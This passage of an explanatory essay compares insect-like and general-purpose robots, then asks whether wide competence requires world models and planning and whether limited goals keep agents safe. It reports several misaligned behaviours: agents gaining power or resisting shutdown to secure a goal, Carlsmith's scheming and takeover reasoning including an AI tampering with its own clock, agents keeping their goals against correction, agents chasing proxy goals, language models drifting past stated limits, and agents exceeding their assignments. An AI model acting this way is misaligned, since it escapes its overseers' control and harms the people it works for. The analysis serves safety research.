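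Figure scored these trials strictly. According to another Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a living room counted as tidy only if all 13 to 15 toys were put away, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Small failure rates add up over such a long task. If a robot has a 56 per cent chance of putting away all 13 toys, and its chance of success is the same and independent for each toy, it must succeed with each one about 96 per cent of the time. The robots had also practised all three chores in other places, so the trials show that they can handle new homes and new objects, but don't show whether they can do new chores.

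In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot scored 92.5 per cent on short tasks like those in its training and 82.5 per cent on one set of long tasks under unfamiliar conditions. A comparison model scored 47.5 per cent on the same long tasks. The long-task scores are based on the number of steps completed, so the robot finished fewer whole tasks than 82.5 per cent might suggest.

Simulated tests allow more tasks and stricter comparisons. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), trained on more than 100,000 hours of robot data, succeeded in 57.4 per cent of attempts on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks. In *OpenRUA* (2026), agents that control the robot by writing code, with no trained robot policy, completed 26.3 per cent of multi-step tasks of types included in the benchmark's training data and 28.1 per cent of those of new types. Both rates are low, but the agents did no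 worse on the new types. Their advantage is that they write a program for each task instead of relying on movements learned from demonstrations.

Another general model did much better when it could keep trying. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of tasks that includes precise handling, memory and long sequences. After one demonstration, the robot succeeded 31.2 per cent of the time with a limit of 60 commands and 47.2 per cent with a limit of 240. The paper attributes the improvement to the robot's ability to recover from failures. A robot with a fixed routine would gain little from extra time once the routine had failed.

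According to Playground, the best language model fully finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. But progress sped up. For two years, the odds that the leading system would outscore a standard model from 2024 had doubled about every five months, and from September 2026 they doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace lasted another year, the leader would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at around $12 each. This forecast could be badly wrong because it projects a year from only three months of data, but today's failure rates are a poor guide to what such robots will be unable to do.

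### Marshall and Barron's doubts, two years on

In 2024, Marshall and Barron doubted that transformers were the right foundation for robots. They were right that transformers need a lot of data. According to 华尔街见闻, Figure's collection of human behaviour grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or about 50,000 hours a day, and the company has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training. Bee-Nav's drone learns a new neighbourhood from one short flight, although, like the bee's twenty minutes, this doesn't count the work that went into the design.

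Their concern about reliability also holds up fairly well. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from late November, ranks robots from level 0, where a person controls every movement, to level 5, where the robot works independently anywhere. It places today's general policies at level 3, where the robot can do multi-step tasks but a person must be ready to help. At level 4, a robot could complete long missions with nobody on site, but the survey found no evidence that any robot has done this consistently across a broad range of work.

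There seems to be less reason to doubt that one general network can replace many specialised ones. The π0.7 model matched networks trained for single jobs, and general language models now outrank dedicated robot models at control. Some specialisation persists in practice. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence offers customers a service for adapting its models to their own applications, and Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google trained its model on every task in the launch video. But customers start from one broad model, so adding a new task costs less than adding a new machine.

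### How the two compare

General robot policies can do a much wider range of tasks than insect-like robots. No insect-like robot has folded a towel, made a bed, brewed an espresso or used an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. Brooks's Herbert, which fetched soda cans, is still one of the closest things to a household robot in this tradition. From Sahabot 2 to Bee-Nav, the insect-like modules improved mostly at finding the way home, while the general networks took on one kind of task after another. This pattern is the hardest to explain on the view that many limited mechanisms are enough.

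Money may account for part of the difference. Research grants paid for part of Bee-Nav, and nobody has spent billions on finding out what a few hundred insect-like modules could do together. The record therefore doesn't prove that such a robot is impossible. But none of the later insect-like robots described here had to coordinate more than about a dozen behaviours, a problem Brooks described in 1990.

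Reliability is harder to compare because the tasks differ so much. Bee-Nav succeeded on every short flight, which no general policy has matched in unfamiliar homes, but flying to within half a metre of a point is easier than making a bed. Both kinds of robot have trouble when the view changes. Wind tilted Bee-Nav's camera and spoiled its images. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that general policies are usually more sensitive to changes in the camera's viewpoint, or in the starting positions of the robot and objects, than to changes in lighting or background.

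Insect-like designs clearly need less computing power. A Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card, easily runs Bee-Nav's network, and Ou and colleagues think a simpler chip might be enough. The main network of Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, nearly half a million times as many as the larger Bee-Nav network, and the company's customers run its models over a connection to its servers. A drone light enough to be safe among greenhouse workers could not carry the hardware for such a large model, and if it relied on a server instead, it would be at risk whenever it lost the connection. The insect-like design may well be better for inspecting tomatoes, the use the Delft group has in mind.

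The two differ most in their ability to take new instructions. A person can tell a robot running π0.7 to pick up "the fruit on the largest plate", and it will usually identify the right fruit. Bee-Nav can't take such instructions. Its owner can give it a new home by having it make another learning flight, but any other change of task requires an engineer to write new software.

Engineers could also give a module like Bee-Nav to an agent that controls a robot by writing code. The agent could then call the module as a tool to get a drone home dependably and with little computation. The module would be as limited as before, but the drone as a whole would go wherever the agent sent it.

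## Does wide competence force an agent to model the world and plan?

Some of the robots with the widest range of tasks, such as those running Physical Intelligence's π0.7, have a built-in world model, but this may only reflect their engineers' design choices. Brooks thought a robot could do without a full model, and many later robot policies have no component designed to predict anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough different multi-step goals must contain a model, even if nobody designed one into it.

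*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term "world model" for many different things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of probabilities, one for each way an action in a given situation might turn out. A robot's model would include, for example, the chance that closing its gripper on a rubber seal picks the seal up.

### What the theorem covers

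The theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a state or taking an action, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

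The agent receives a goal as input and then acts. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the same δ applies to every goal up to depth n.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most:

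√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error in the estimate is at most 0.075, and at depth 401 it is at most 0.037. A failure rate of 0.9 raises the limit at depth 101 to 0.22, but the estimate is still useful, and greater depth would lower that limit. An agent that can achieve very long goals even occasionally must therefore have learned a lot about how its world works.

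The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. If P is 0.01, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is larger than P itself. A robot could be competent in this sense without having learned that one seal in a hundred splits during fitting.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent pairs of goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a seal on 70 per cent of attempts, and we want to infer this number from the robot's choices alone. We tell the robot it can succeed in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then pick up the seal at most k times in ten attempts, or press a red button and then pick it up more than k times in ten. The first press commits it to one of these.

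When k is 6, the robot has a 65 per cent chance of picking up the seal more than six times, so the best choice is red. When k is 7, it has a 62 per cent chance of picking it up at most seven times, so the best choice is green. We can infer from the robot's switch to green when k reaches 7 that the gripper works about seven times in ten.

A less competent robot might switch slightly too early or too late. If its failure rate is 0.5, it can choose the worse option only when that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It must then switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. More attempts make the estimate more precise, but they also make the goal deeper. Each attempt counts as two subgoals and the button as one, so a goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21.

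Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those that had 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment tests only the method of extracting a model. The claim that an agent without a built-in model must acquire one is supported only by the proof.

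### Agents that look one step ahead

The result is different for an agent whose goals must all come true at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely the action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to learn anything about these probabilities from the choices of even a perfect one-step agent. Their proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so all choices are equally good, whatever those effects are.

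This shows that one-step agents can do without a model, though they may still have one. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals with several stages, and a long journey alone doesn't meet that condition. A desert ant may take thousands of steps to get home, but repeatedly applying a rule for turning towards home is enough to produce them all.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter for insects

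No one can give a bee an arbitrary goal and see what it does. The closest experiment is probably one in which researchers used a laser to activate a fly's goal cells, which changed only the direction it walked. Bee-Nav's drone accepts only one kind of goal, a new home. A robot running π0.7 fits the theorem better because it accepts many instructions, but nobody has shown that its failure rate stays below some limit for all goals of a given depth.

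Insects also fail completely at many tasks. The untrained bumblebees that never opened the locked box had a failure rate δ of 1, or very close to it, for that goal. When δ is 1, the formula divides by zero and puts no limit on the error. Bees and robots also can't always return to an earlier state, since a robot can permanently break a pump.

Bees also can't see most of their surroundings, but newer work has largely removed the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world and act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. The result is less practical than it sounds because the goals in the proof have no deadline. After the first choice, an agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random until it reaches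 the right place, so it needs to know only which of the two alternatives is more likely.

Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow. An agent may also need no knowledge of the underlying world if its goals concern only what it observes. Both exceptions matter for real animals and robots, which have limited time and can check their success only through their senses.

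A result in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) applies more naturally to insects. It assumes only that the agent does well on average over some set of tasks, and it shows when such an agent must have a memory. Suppose a desert ant is on a salt pan that looks the same on both sides of the nest. If the nest is to the west, walking west gets the ant home 80 per cent of the time and walking east 20 per cent. If the nest is to the east, the odds are reversed. An ant that can't tell the two cases apart will get home 50 per cent of the time, averaged over the two cases, which is 37.5 per cent below the best possible rate of 80 per cent. To do better, it must remember something that distinguishes the cases, such as its home vector.

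But Nayebi's theorems show only that an agent must keep track of the differences its tasks depend on. The ant needs no information about places it never visits. The theorems also don't settle whether bees have a cognitive map, since a set of separate vector memories might be enough for everything a bee has to do.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents able to carry out a range of instructions in language must have partial world models, which cover only the states and actions that matter for what the user wants. In tests with tabletop robots, agents using partial models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than agents using full models. A builder who limits a robot's tasks can therefore limit what it has to model, and may get a better robot.

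### Having a model without planning with it

Richens and colleagues note that they prove a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. A robot could, for example, follow an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal in every situation. Someone could extract the probabilities from the table by looking up the answers to the red and green button questions, but the robot would never predict anything or compare two plans. This is compatible with much of what Brooks believed, because the model in the table is only implicit.

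A table like this soon becomes impossible to build because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). An agent that can handle a wide range of deep goals must therefore work out at least some of its answers when it needs them. Predicting the results of its actions is an obvious way to do this, though the theorem doesn't show it is the only way.

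### When a forager should plan

Planning may help even where it isn't necessary. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compared several strategies in a simulated world that resembles an insect's in some respects. Each day, an agent leaves home to find food on a grid with barriers. It sees only the cells next to it and must track its position by path integration. Some barriers move overnight, and the agent sometimes ends up in a different cell from the one it meant to enter.

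The simplest agent moves at random. A "greedy" agent can smell which moves bring it closer to the food, and wanders for a while when barriers block them all. Other agents remember which cells they have visited that day and go to the least visited one, or repeat yesterday's route. The most sophisticated agent remembers where it saw food and barriers over several days and estimates how likely each is to be there still. It then plans a path on its map, and replans if it hits an unexpected barrier. The table gives the number of steps to food on a 15 by 15 grid. Barriers filled 30 per cent of the cells, a tenth of the barriers moved each night, and 2 per cent of the agents' moves went wrong.

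| Strategy | Average | Median | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1,965 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| Smell, then wandering | 200 | 37 | 3,300 |
| Smell, then least-visited cells | 99 | 33 | 1,800 |
| Yesterday's route, then least-visited cells | 209 | 155 | 1,700 |
| Map and planning, then least-visited cells | 80 | 35 | 1,700 |
| Complete knowledge | 15.5 | 14 | 51 |

On a typical day, the planner did only slightly better than the greedy wanderer, with a median of 35 steps against 37. Its average was much better mainly because the wanderer had bad days when it kept returning to dead ends. A greedy agent that remembered where it had been that day got most of this improvement without planning. It needed 99 steps on average, about half as many as the greedy wanderer and not many more than the planner.

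Planning helped much more when the food was farther away and the agent always knew its own position. With no movement errors, the greedy wanderer sometimes needed 30 or more times as many steps as the planner, and its disadvantage grew with the size of the grid. But when movement errors were frequent, the planner's position estimate drifted, its map became unreliable, and the greedy wanderer could do better. On larger grids, errors had more time to build up. A real bee would probably cope better with drift because, unlike these agents, it can use remembered views to correct its estimate of its position.

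Memory also has to suit how the world changes. When the food alternated between two corners, a planner that remembered only one day went to the wrong corner and needed 178 steps on average, slightly more than the greedy wanderer. With two days of memory, it needed 28.

Madani and colleagues also tried a standard learning method with no explicit map. Even with no barriers, it averaged 80 steps over the first 20 days, and with barriers in a tenth of the cells it sometimes took tens of thousands of steps a day. This suggests that a map helps an agent learn quickly, though one method's failure is weak evidence about other methods without a map. The comparison between the planner and the greedy agent favours the planner by ignoring the computation each agent needs, which matters for an insect or a small drone. But it also helps the greedy agent by giving it a sense of smell that is never wrong.

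### Plans that nobody programmed

Leaving the planner out of a robot may not prevent it from planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that a neural network can learn to plan without a built-in planner. They studied a network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, over 250 million moves. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so Sokoban, unlike Kirsh's jigsaw, has many dead ends, where one careless push makes the puzzle impossible to solve.

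The network has no separate world model or search program, although it processes each position three times before it moves. Bush and colleagues first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed many of its later moves.

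The researchers then watched these predictions change as the network processed a position. The predicted routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. The network sometimes started with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made it wait five moves before acting, the predictions came closer to what it eventually did.

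This evidence alone would not show that the network used the routes to choose its moves, so Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 more where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route, but they altered its activity so that it represented the long one. The player then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random changes of similar size. Changing a box's route was harder, and worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

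This is strong evidence that this network plans, but it is less clear how often other networks would learn to. The network's layout matches the squares of the board, which probably makes routes easy to represent. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a less convenient setting. Still, an engineer can't assume that a robot is purely reactive just because nobody gave it a planner.

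### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess seems to provide evidence against this. Deep Blue relied on search, but some newer programs play extremely well without a search program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a 270-million-parameter network that reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero that also plays at grandmaster level with only one pass through the network per position.

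Engines that use search still lead computer chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search. Those ratings come from games between computers, so the gap between them and 2895 doesn't measure how much search adds.

The searchless networks also depend on search that other programs did earlier. To train the 2024 network, its makers had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in positions from ten million games, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the result as a search algorithm distilled into a network. Leela's networks learn from games in which the program searches before it moves. The networks may also look ahead internally during play, since Bush and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this in a chess-playing network.

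The chess networks are therefore rather like insects, which can act well immediately because evolution shaped most of their behavior beforehand. Preparing in advance works in chess because the rules never change, so what a network learns from one game still applies in the next. A household robot will face more problems that nobody has worked through in advance.

### How much planning is unavoidable

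An agent with many goals can hardly avoid some modelling, but its model can leave out whatever its tasks don't depend on. The argument that it must also plan is weaker. Planning seems hardest to replace when the situation is new, mistakes are hard to undo, and no earlier process has found the answer. The pump repair robot with an empty parts bin may face all three conditions at once.

Even so, the robot needs to search only a few steps ahead, and only for one pump. The successful planners described above had similar limits. Each time Madani and colleagues' forager planned, it tried at most five searches, each for a path to one remembered food site. The Sokoban network's plans didn't extend beyond the board. None of this evidence shows that a competent agent needs open-ended planning.

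Soares argued that longer tasks require persistence, and Richens and colleagues' formula implies that an agent which succeeds at deeper goals must have a more accurate world model. A robot that builds houses would need a much better model than one that changes seals. Its designers could still divide the work into stages and limit the search within each, as π0.7 divides cleaning a kitchen into short steps. But the robot might then miss a plan that makes an early stage harder to make a later one much easier.

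A more accurate world model is also useful for more goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to find a good way of pursuing any well-defined objective in the same world. A bee given a new goal could do little to achieve it because it knows little that would help. A robot with a wide range of skills would not be limited by ignorance in this way, so its safety would depend more on what goals it has and how far it is allowed to search for ways to achieve them.

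## Do limited goals stay limited, and do they make an agent safe?

A builder who gives a robot wide skills and a good world model is relying on its goals to keep it safe. Limited goals must remove the robot's reasons for doing harm, and they must stay limited after training and long use. The time horizon is the easiest limit to check, because simple arithmetic shows which motives it removes.

### When a better tool pays

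Suppose a workshop robot makes one part per step. It could stop work for 10 steps to build a tool that would triple its output to three parts per step. If it counts only the parts it will make in the next H steps, it gets H parts without the tool and 3(H − 10) with it. The tool pays only if:

3(H − 10) > H, which means H > 15

With a horizon of 12 steps, the robot would make 6 parts with the tool and 12 without it. With a horizon of 20, it would make 30 with the tool and 20 without. Many instrumental subgoals, such as gaining money or influence, also require effort or resources now and bring benefits later, so a short enough horizon removes the motive for them. The quality of the tool matters little, since even a tool that multiplied output by 100 would need a horizon of more than 10 steps, the time it takes to build.

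*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent designed this way. It learns and acts indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead, so it never develops a capability that would take longer than that to make up for the effort. By contrast, a robot with a deadline, which must make as many parts as possible in exactly 1,000 steps, will build the tool at once and make 2,970. A robot that always looks 12 steps ahead will never build the tool and will make 1,000 parts in the same time. Its owner loses about two thirds of the possible output, and so has a good reason to lengthen the horizon.

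Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to takeovers in *Scheming AIs*. Some AI systems might care only about their reward within an episode, the stretch of work on which training scores them. If seizing control would take six months, a system with shorter episodes has no incentive to attempt or assist it. It might even report other AIs planning a takeover, if that earned it reward within the episode. Carlsmith adds that anyone reassured by such a limit needs to make sure it holds.

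A time limit on an agent's goal may not hold if the agent can interfere with how its time is measured. Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that an AI could find ways to stop and start its internal clock. But he also expects short-sighted agents to be more willing to give up power once they are done with it.

A short horizon also doesn't stop an agent from taking power that is easy to get. If someone had left the finished tool on the next bench, one step away, even a robot that looked only two steps ahead would benefit from taking it. An AI agent that comes across an administrator's password is in much the same position.

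### Honey for a winter the forager won't see

The main objection to relying on a short horizon comes from honeybees. Summer workers typically live for four to six weeks, according to *Neuronal Plasticity in the Mushroom Bodies of Winter Bees*, so a bee that forages in June dies long before the first frost. The bees that need the honey emerge around autumn and can live for up to eight months. The colony's survival depends on these last generations, which live on the stored honey until brood rearing can start again (*How stressors disrupt honey bee biological traits and overwintering mechanisms*).

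Bees don't need to look ahead to winter to hoard honey. Evolution has left them with habits that prepare the colony for winter but respond to present conditions, such as empty comb. Wu and colleagues (2024), in the journal *Animal Behaviour*, cite an older finding that bees perform more waggle dances in colonies with more empty comb. For *A Look into the Cell*, a study of how bees store honey, researchers replaced full honeycombs with empty ones in summer and supplied sugar water to get the bees to store it.

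Training could do the same to a machine. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how developers now train language-model agents by reinforcement learning on whole long tasks, rewarding them for the outcome. In an earlier report, Carlsmith expects training on tasks with many steps to produce far-sighted agents by default. A builder could respond by capping how far ahead the agent plans. But training might instead produce an agent like the bee, with short-sighted habits that happened to work well over the long run, and the cap would not remove those habits.

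Engineers might train a repair robot on simulated years of work and score it on the number of pumps still running at the end. Robots that picked up spare seals whenever they passed a full bin would tend to score well. The finished robot might do this without predicting a shortage, and would keep doing it even if the engineers limited it to planning one minute ahead. To detect such a habit, they could use a version of the devaluation test: guarantee the robot a permanent supply of seals and check whether it still collects them.

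Thorstad describes a real, though very simple, case in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then chopped as fast as it could in new places until it had deforested them. Both agents learned to pursue something that was useful in training and kept pursuing it after it stopped helping.

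Honeybees' hoarding is fairly harmless because the bees' methods are limited. A colony will sting a robber, but it won't work out how to take over the neighbouring hives. A robot with the same kind of habit and a general planner could be much more harmful, since the planner might find new ways to satisfy an urge nobody knew the robot had. A builder who wants a short horizon therefore has to consider both how far ahead the robot plans and the period over which training rewards it.

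### Three ways to fetch one sample

Limiting how much a robot has to do seems simpler. A robot that has to fetch one soil sample and put it in a tray has a small goal, but whether it ever finishes depends on its stopping rule.

Suppose the robot sometimes drops samples, so after one trip the tray has a 90 per cent chance of containing one. The robot can check with its camera, which always detects a sample that is there. If the tray is empty, the camera mistakes a shadow for a sample 30 per cent of the time, independently on each look. Whenever the robot sees an empty tray, it can make another trip.

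A robot that acts once makes the trip and stops. One time in ten, it leaves the tray empty.

A robot that stops at 95 per cent confidence also takes a look. If it sees a sample, its confidence rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), or 96.8 per cent, and it stops.

A robot that maximises the probability of success has no reason to stop there. A second positive look brings its confidence to 99.0 per cent and a third to 99.7 per cent, but no number of looks brings it to 100. Each look might reveal an empty tray that the robot could still refill, so looking again always has some value, while stopping has none. Once further looks add almost nothing, the robot can raise the probability by fetching a spare sample, guarding the tray, or keeping people out of the room, even though its goal is still only one sample.

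*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that a robot sent to fetch coffee would need to survive only until it had fetched it. But the third robot's fetching never ends, so it always has a reason to stay switched on.

Penalising the robot for effort would make it stop looking. Under the same assumptions, and if a replacement trip also works nine times in ten, the first look raises the chance of success by about 6 percentage points, the second by 2 and the third by 0.6. If the penalty for each look is equivalent to one percentage point, the robot stops after two. The weakness is that the penalty covers only the kinds of effort the builder thought to include, so if the robot can use a colleague's camera without penalty, it will keep looking.

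The 95 per cent rule has its own problems, because it sets a stopping point without restricting how the robot reaches it. If the lens were so dirty that its pictures were useless, the robot could pass the threshold by making a second trip, which would give it a 99 per cent chance of at least one sample and an 81 per cent chance of two. The rule also permits a plan that shuts down the whole laboratory to protect the tray, although it doesn't favour that plan over a harmless one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that a wide range of decision-making rules lead to power-seeking tendencies, so abandoning strict maximisation isn't enough to remove them.

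### An agent with random desires

The goals of the repair robot and the sample robot were chosen for the example, but Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant to hold for most goals, including ones nobody has thought of. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis on Sia, an imaginary agent who is superintelligent and perfectly rational, and whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. Gallow asks whether we can predict anything about what she will choose.

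Random desires are as likely to favour one of two options as the other, however different their consequences. With three or more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases in what random desires favour.

Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible outcomes mixes some she likes with some she dislikes, so its value to her tends to be middling. An option with one certain outcome is more often the best, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one example with three options, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

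She also tends to choose whatever leaves her more choices later. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first only one time in five and otherwise waits.

Finally, she tends to keep her present desires. Suppose that changing them would make her choose prize A, while keeping them would leave her free to choose A or B. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, keeping them allows two outcomes and changing them allows only one. If all three are equally likely to be the one she most wants, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

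None of these biases is a drive to survive or to gather resources. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. The bias towards later choices makes her more likely to play. If her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her mind or hoarding resources would only delay her. Gallow concludes that the thesis has some truth but is "mostly false".

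This helps the case for limited goals, but less than it might seem. Engineers don't choose goals at random, so a company is far more likely to ask for as many parts as possible this year than for a random arrangement of the world. A robot with that goal and a long enough horizon has a reason to build the tool. The milk example is reassuring about technology and resources, but an agent that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible still has a reason to push to the front of the queue. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also notes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find a lack of support for the claim that agents will seek power, and don't claim a comprehensive argument against it.

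*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects even the bias towards keeping one's desires. It argues, roughly, that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to serve any goal it still has, so rationality doesn't require the agent to keep it. If rational agents do preserve their goals, a small goal will tend to stay small, but the agent may resist attempts to correct a mistake in it. If they don't, correction may be easier, but the builder can't count on rationality to keep the goal small.

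### Asking language models to keep a level steady

Experiments can test whether actual AI systems respect a limit. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, very simple tasks, two of them based on homeostasis. Each model did ten runs of each task, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the rules, the current state, its rewards and a full record of what had happened so far, and answered with a number or a pair of numbers.

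In the simplest version of homeostasis, each model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model could add to the quantity but not subtract from it, so when the level was too high, the model had to wait. Both models mostly succeeded.

When given two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, the models often started well but then let one grow far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity and finished 227 units above the target. In another run, it finished nearly 11,000 units above.

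The rewards didn't justify this. A model gained one point for each unit it added, but lost ten points for each unit of deviation once a quantity was more than 10 units from its target. Near the end of the worst run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units and losing about 110,000 points per step. Still, the small reward for adding units had no upper limit, and a cleaner test of homeostasis would leave out that reward.

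Another task had no set points. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns from each and a penalty for imbalance between them. Both models tended to put everything into one total. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended up with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the task's formula, its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned about 6 in the other total, and the imbalance penalty was 460 points per step. An explicit instruction to balance the totals helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

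Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that they observed the models' behaviour and not its cause, so their results don't establish that the models had acquired an unlimited goal. One possible cause they suggest is that a model starts to copy the pattern of its own earlier answers. That would fit the worst run, in which GPT-4o mini added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units on successive steps, and more than 60 steps later was adding 310, 315, 320 and 325. This looks more like counting in fives than trying to maximise the total. Other possible causes are a habit of maximising left over from training, or difficulty in keeping two objectives separate.

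Whatever the cause, the models failed to keep to a limit they seemed to understand. Being able to explain a limit evidently doesn't guarantee keeping to it for 100 steps. This bears on Thorstad's doubt that advanced systems will repeat the mistake of the key-collecting agent, which rests partly on the fact that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be wrong. But an absurd number in a text simulation doesn't change Thorstad's main claim, that no known example comes close to a catastrophic error.

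The experiment is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out the patterns by hand and didn't report overall rates. Both models are also far behind those of late 2026, which may do much better on these tasks. But the general problem remains. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "goal drift" for agents that depart from their original objective as tasks get longer. In 2026, several AI agents also went well beyond the limited assignments people had given them, which shows that giving an agent a limited task doesn't guarantee that its goal is limited.

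### Bottles, lamps and false larvae

Insects rarely fail by becoming too ambitious. More often, something in their surroundings triggers the right behaviour at the wrong time.

Male jewel beetles in Western Australia have tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, because the shiny brown glass with small bumps resembles an enormous female. Some kept trying while ants attacked them. Many flying insects keep their backs to the brightest part of their surroundings, which for most of evolutionary history was the sky. Near a lamp at night, the same reflex tilts them and makes them fly in loops. Army ants follow the scent trail of the ants in front. If a group gets cut off and its leaders run into its own trail, the ants may march in a circle until they die.

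In each case, the animal relies on a cue that used to be dependable, as the desert ant relies on its home vector. Limiting the animal's goals would not help, since a male beetle that wants only one mate can still spend the day trying to mate with a bottle.

Other animals exploit such cues. The caterpillars of some blue butterflies smell so much like ant larvae that ants carry them into the nest and feed them, sometimes at the expense of their own young. Beekeepers exploit bees more gently by adding empty comb for them to fill.

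Honeybees can also make harmful choices without being deceived. *Absence of food alternatives promotes risk-prone feeding of unpalatable substances* reports that caged bees preferred palatable sugar when they could choose, but were more willing to take food they would otherwise have rejected when they had no alternative. The study suggests that a colony in winter might use up its good stores first and then eat honey that is unpalatable or even toxic. A robot with a fixed list of acceptable actions could have the same problem if every action on the list were bad and the list didn't include waiting or calling for help.

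A narrow robot may therefore be less ambitious but easier to exploit, as critics say of homeostatic agents. If the pump repair robot stops when a sensor reads dry, anyone can keep it working by wetting the sensor, or make it stop early by faking a dry reading.

A robot with a grand goal and the same single sensor would be just as easy to fool. An agent is harder to fool if it can check one cue against others and notice when they conflict. A robot that knew where the water in a pump came from might detect a problem if the sensor was wet when the pump was empty. Builders who want to limit a robot's ambition therefore have some reason to limit its goals and permitted means before they limit its understanding. But the same understanding also makes the robot better at finding unwanted ways to reach its goal.

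### Many small agents

Even if every robot keeps to its limits, many robots together can have effects that none of them pursues. If each robot takes only one sample, a thousand robots will still take a thousand samples, perhaps all from the same flower bed.

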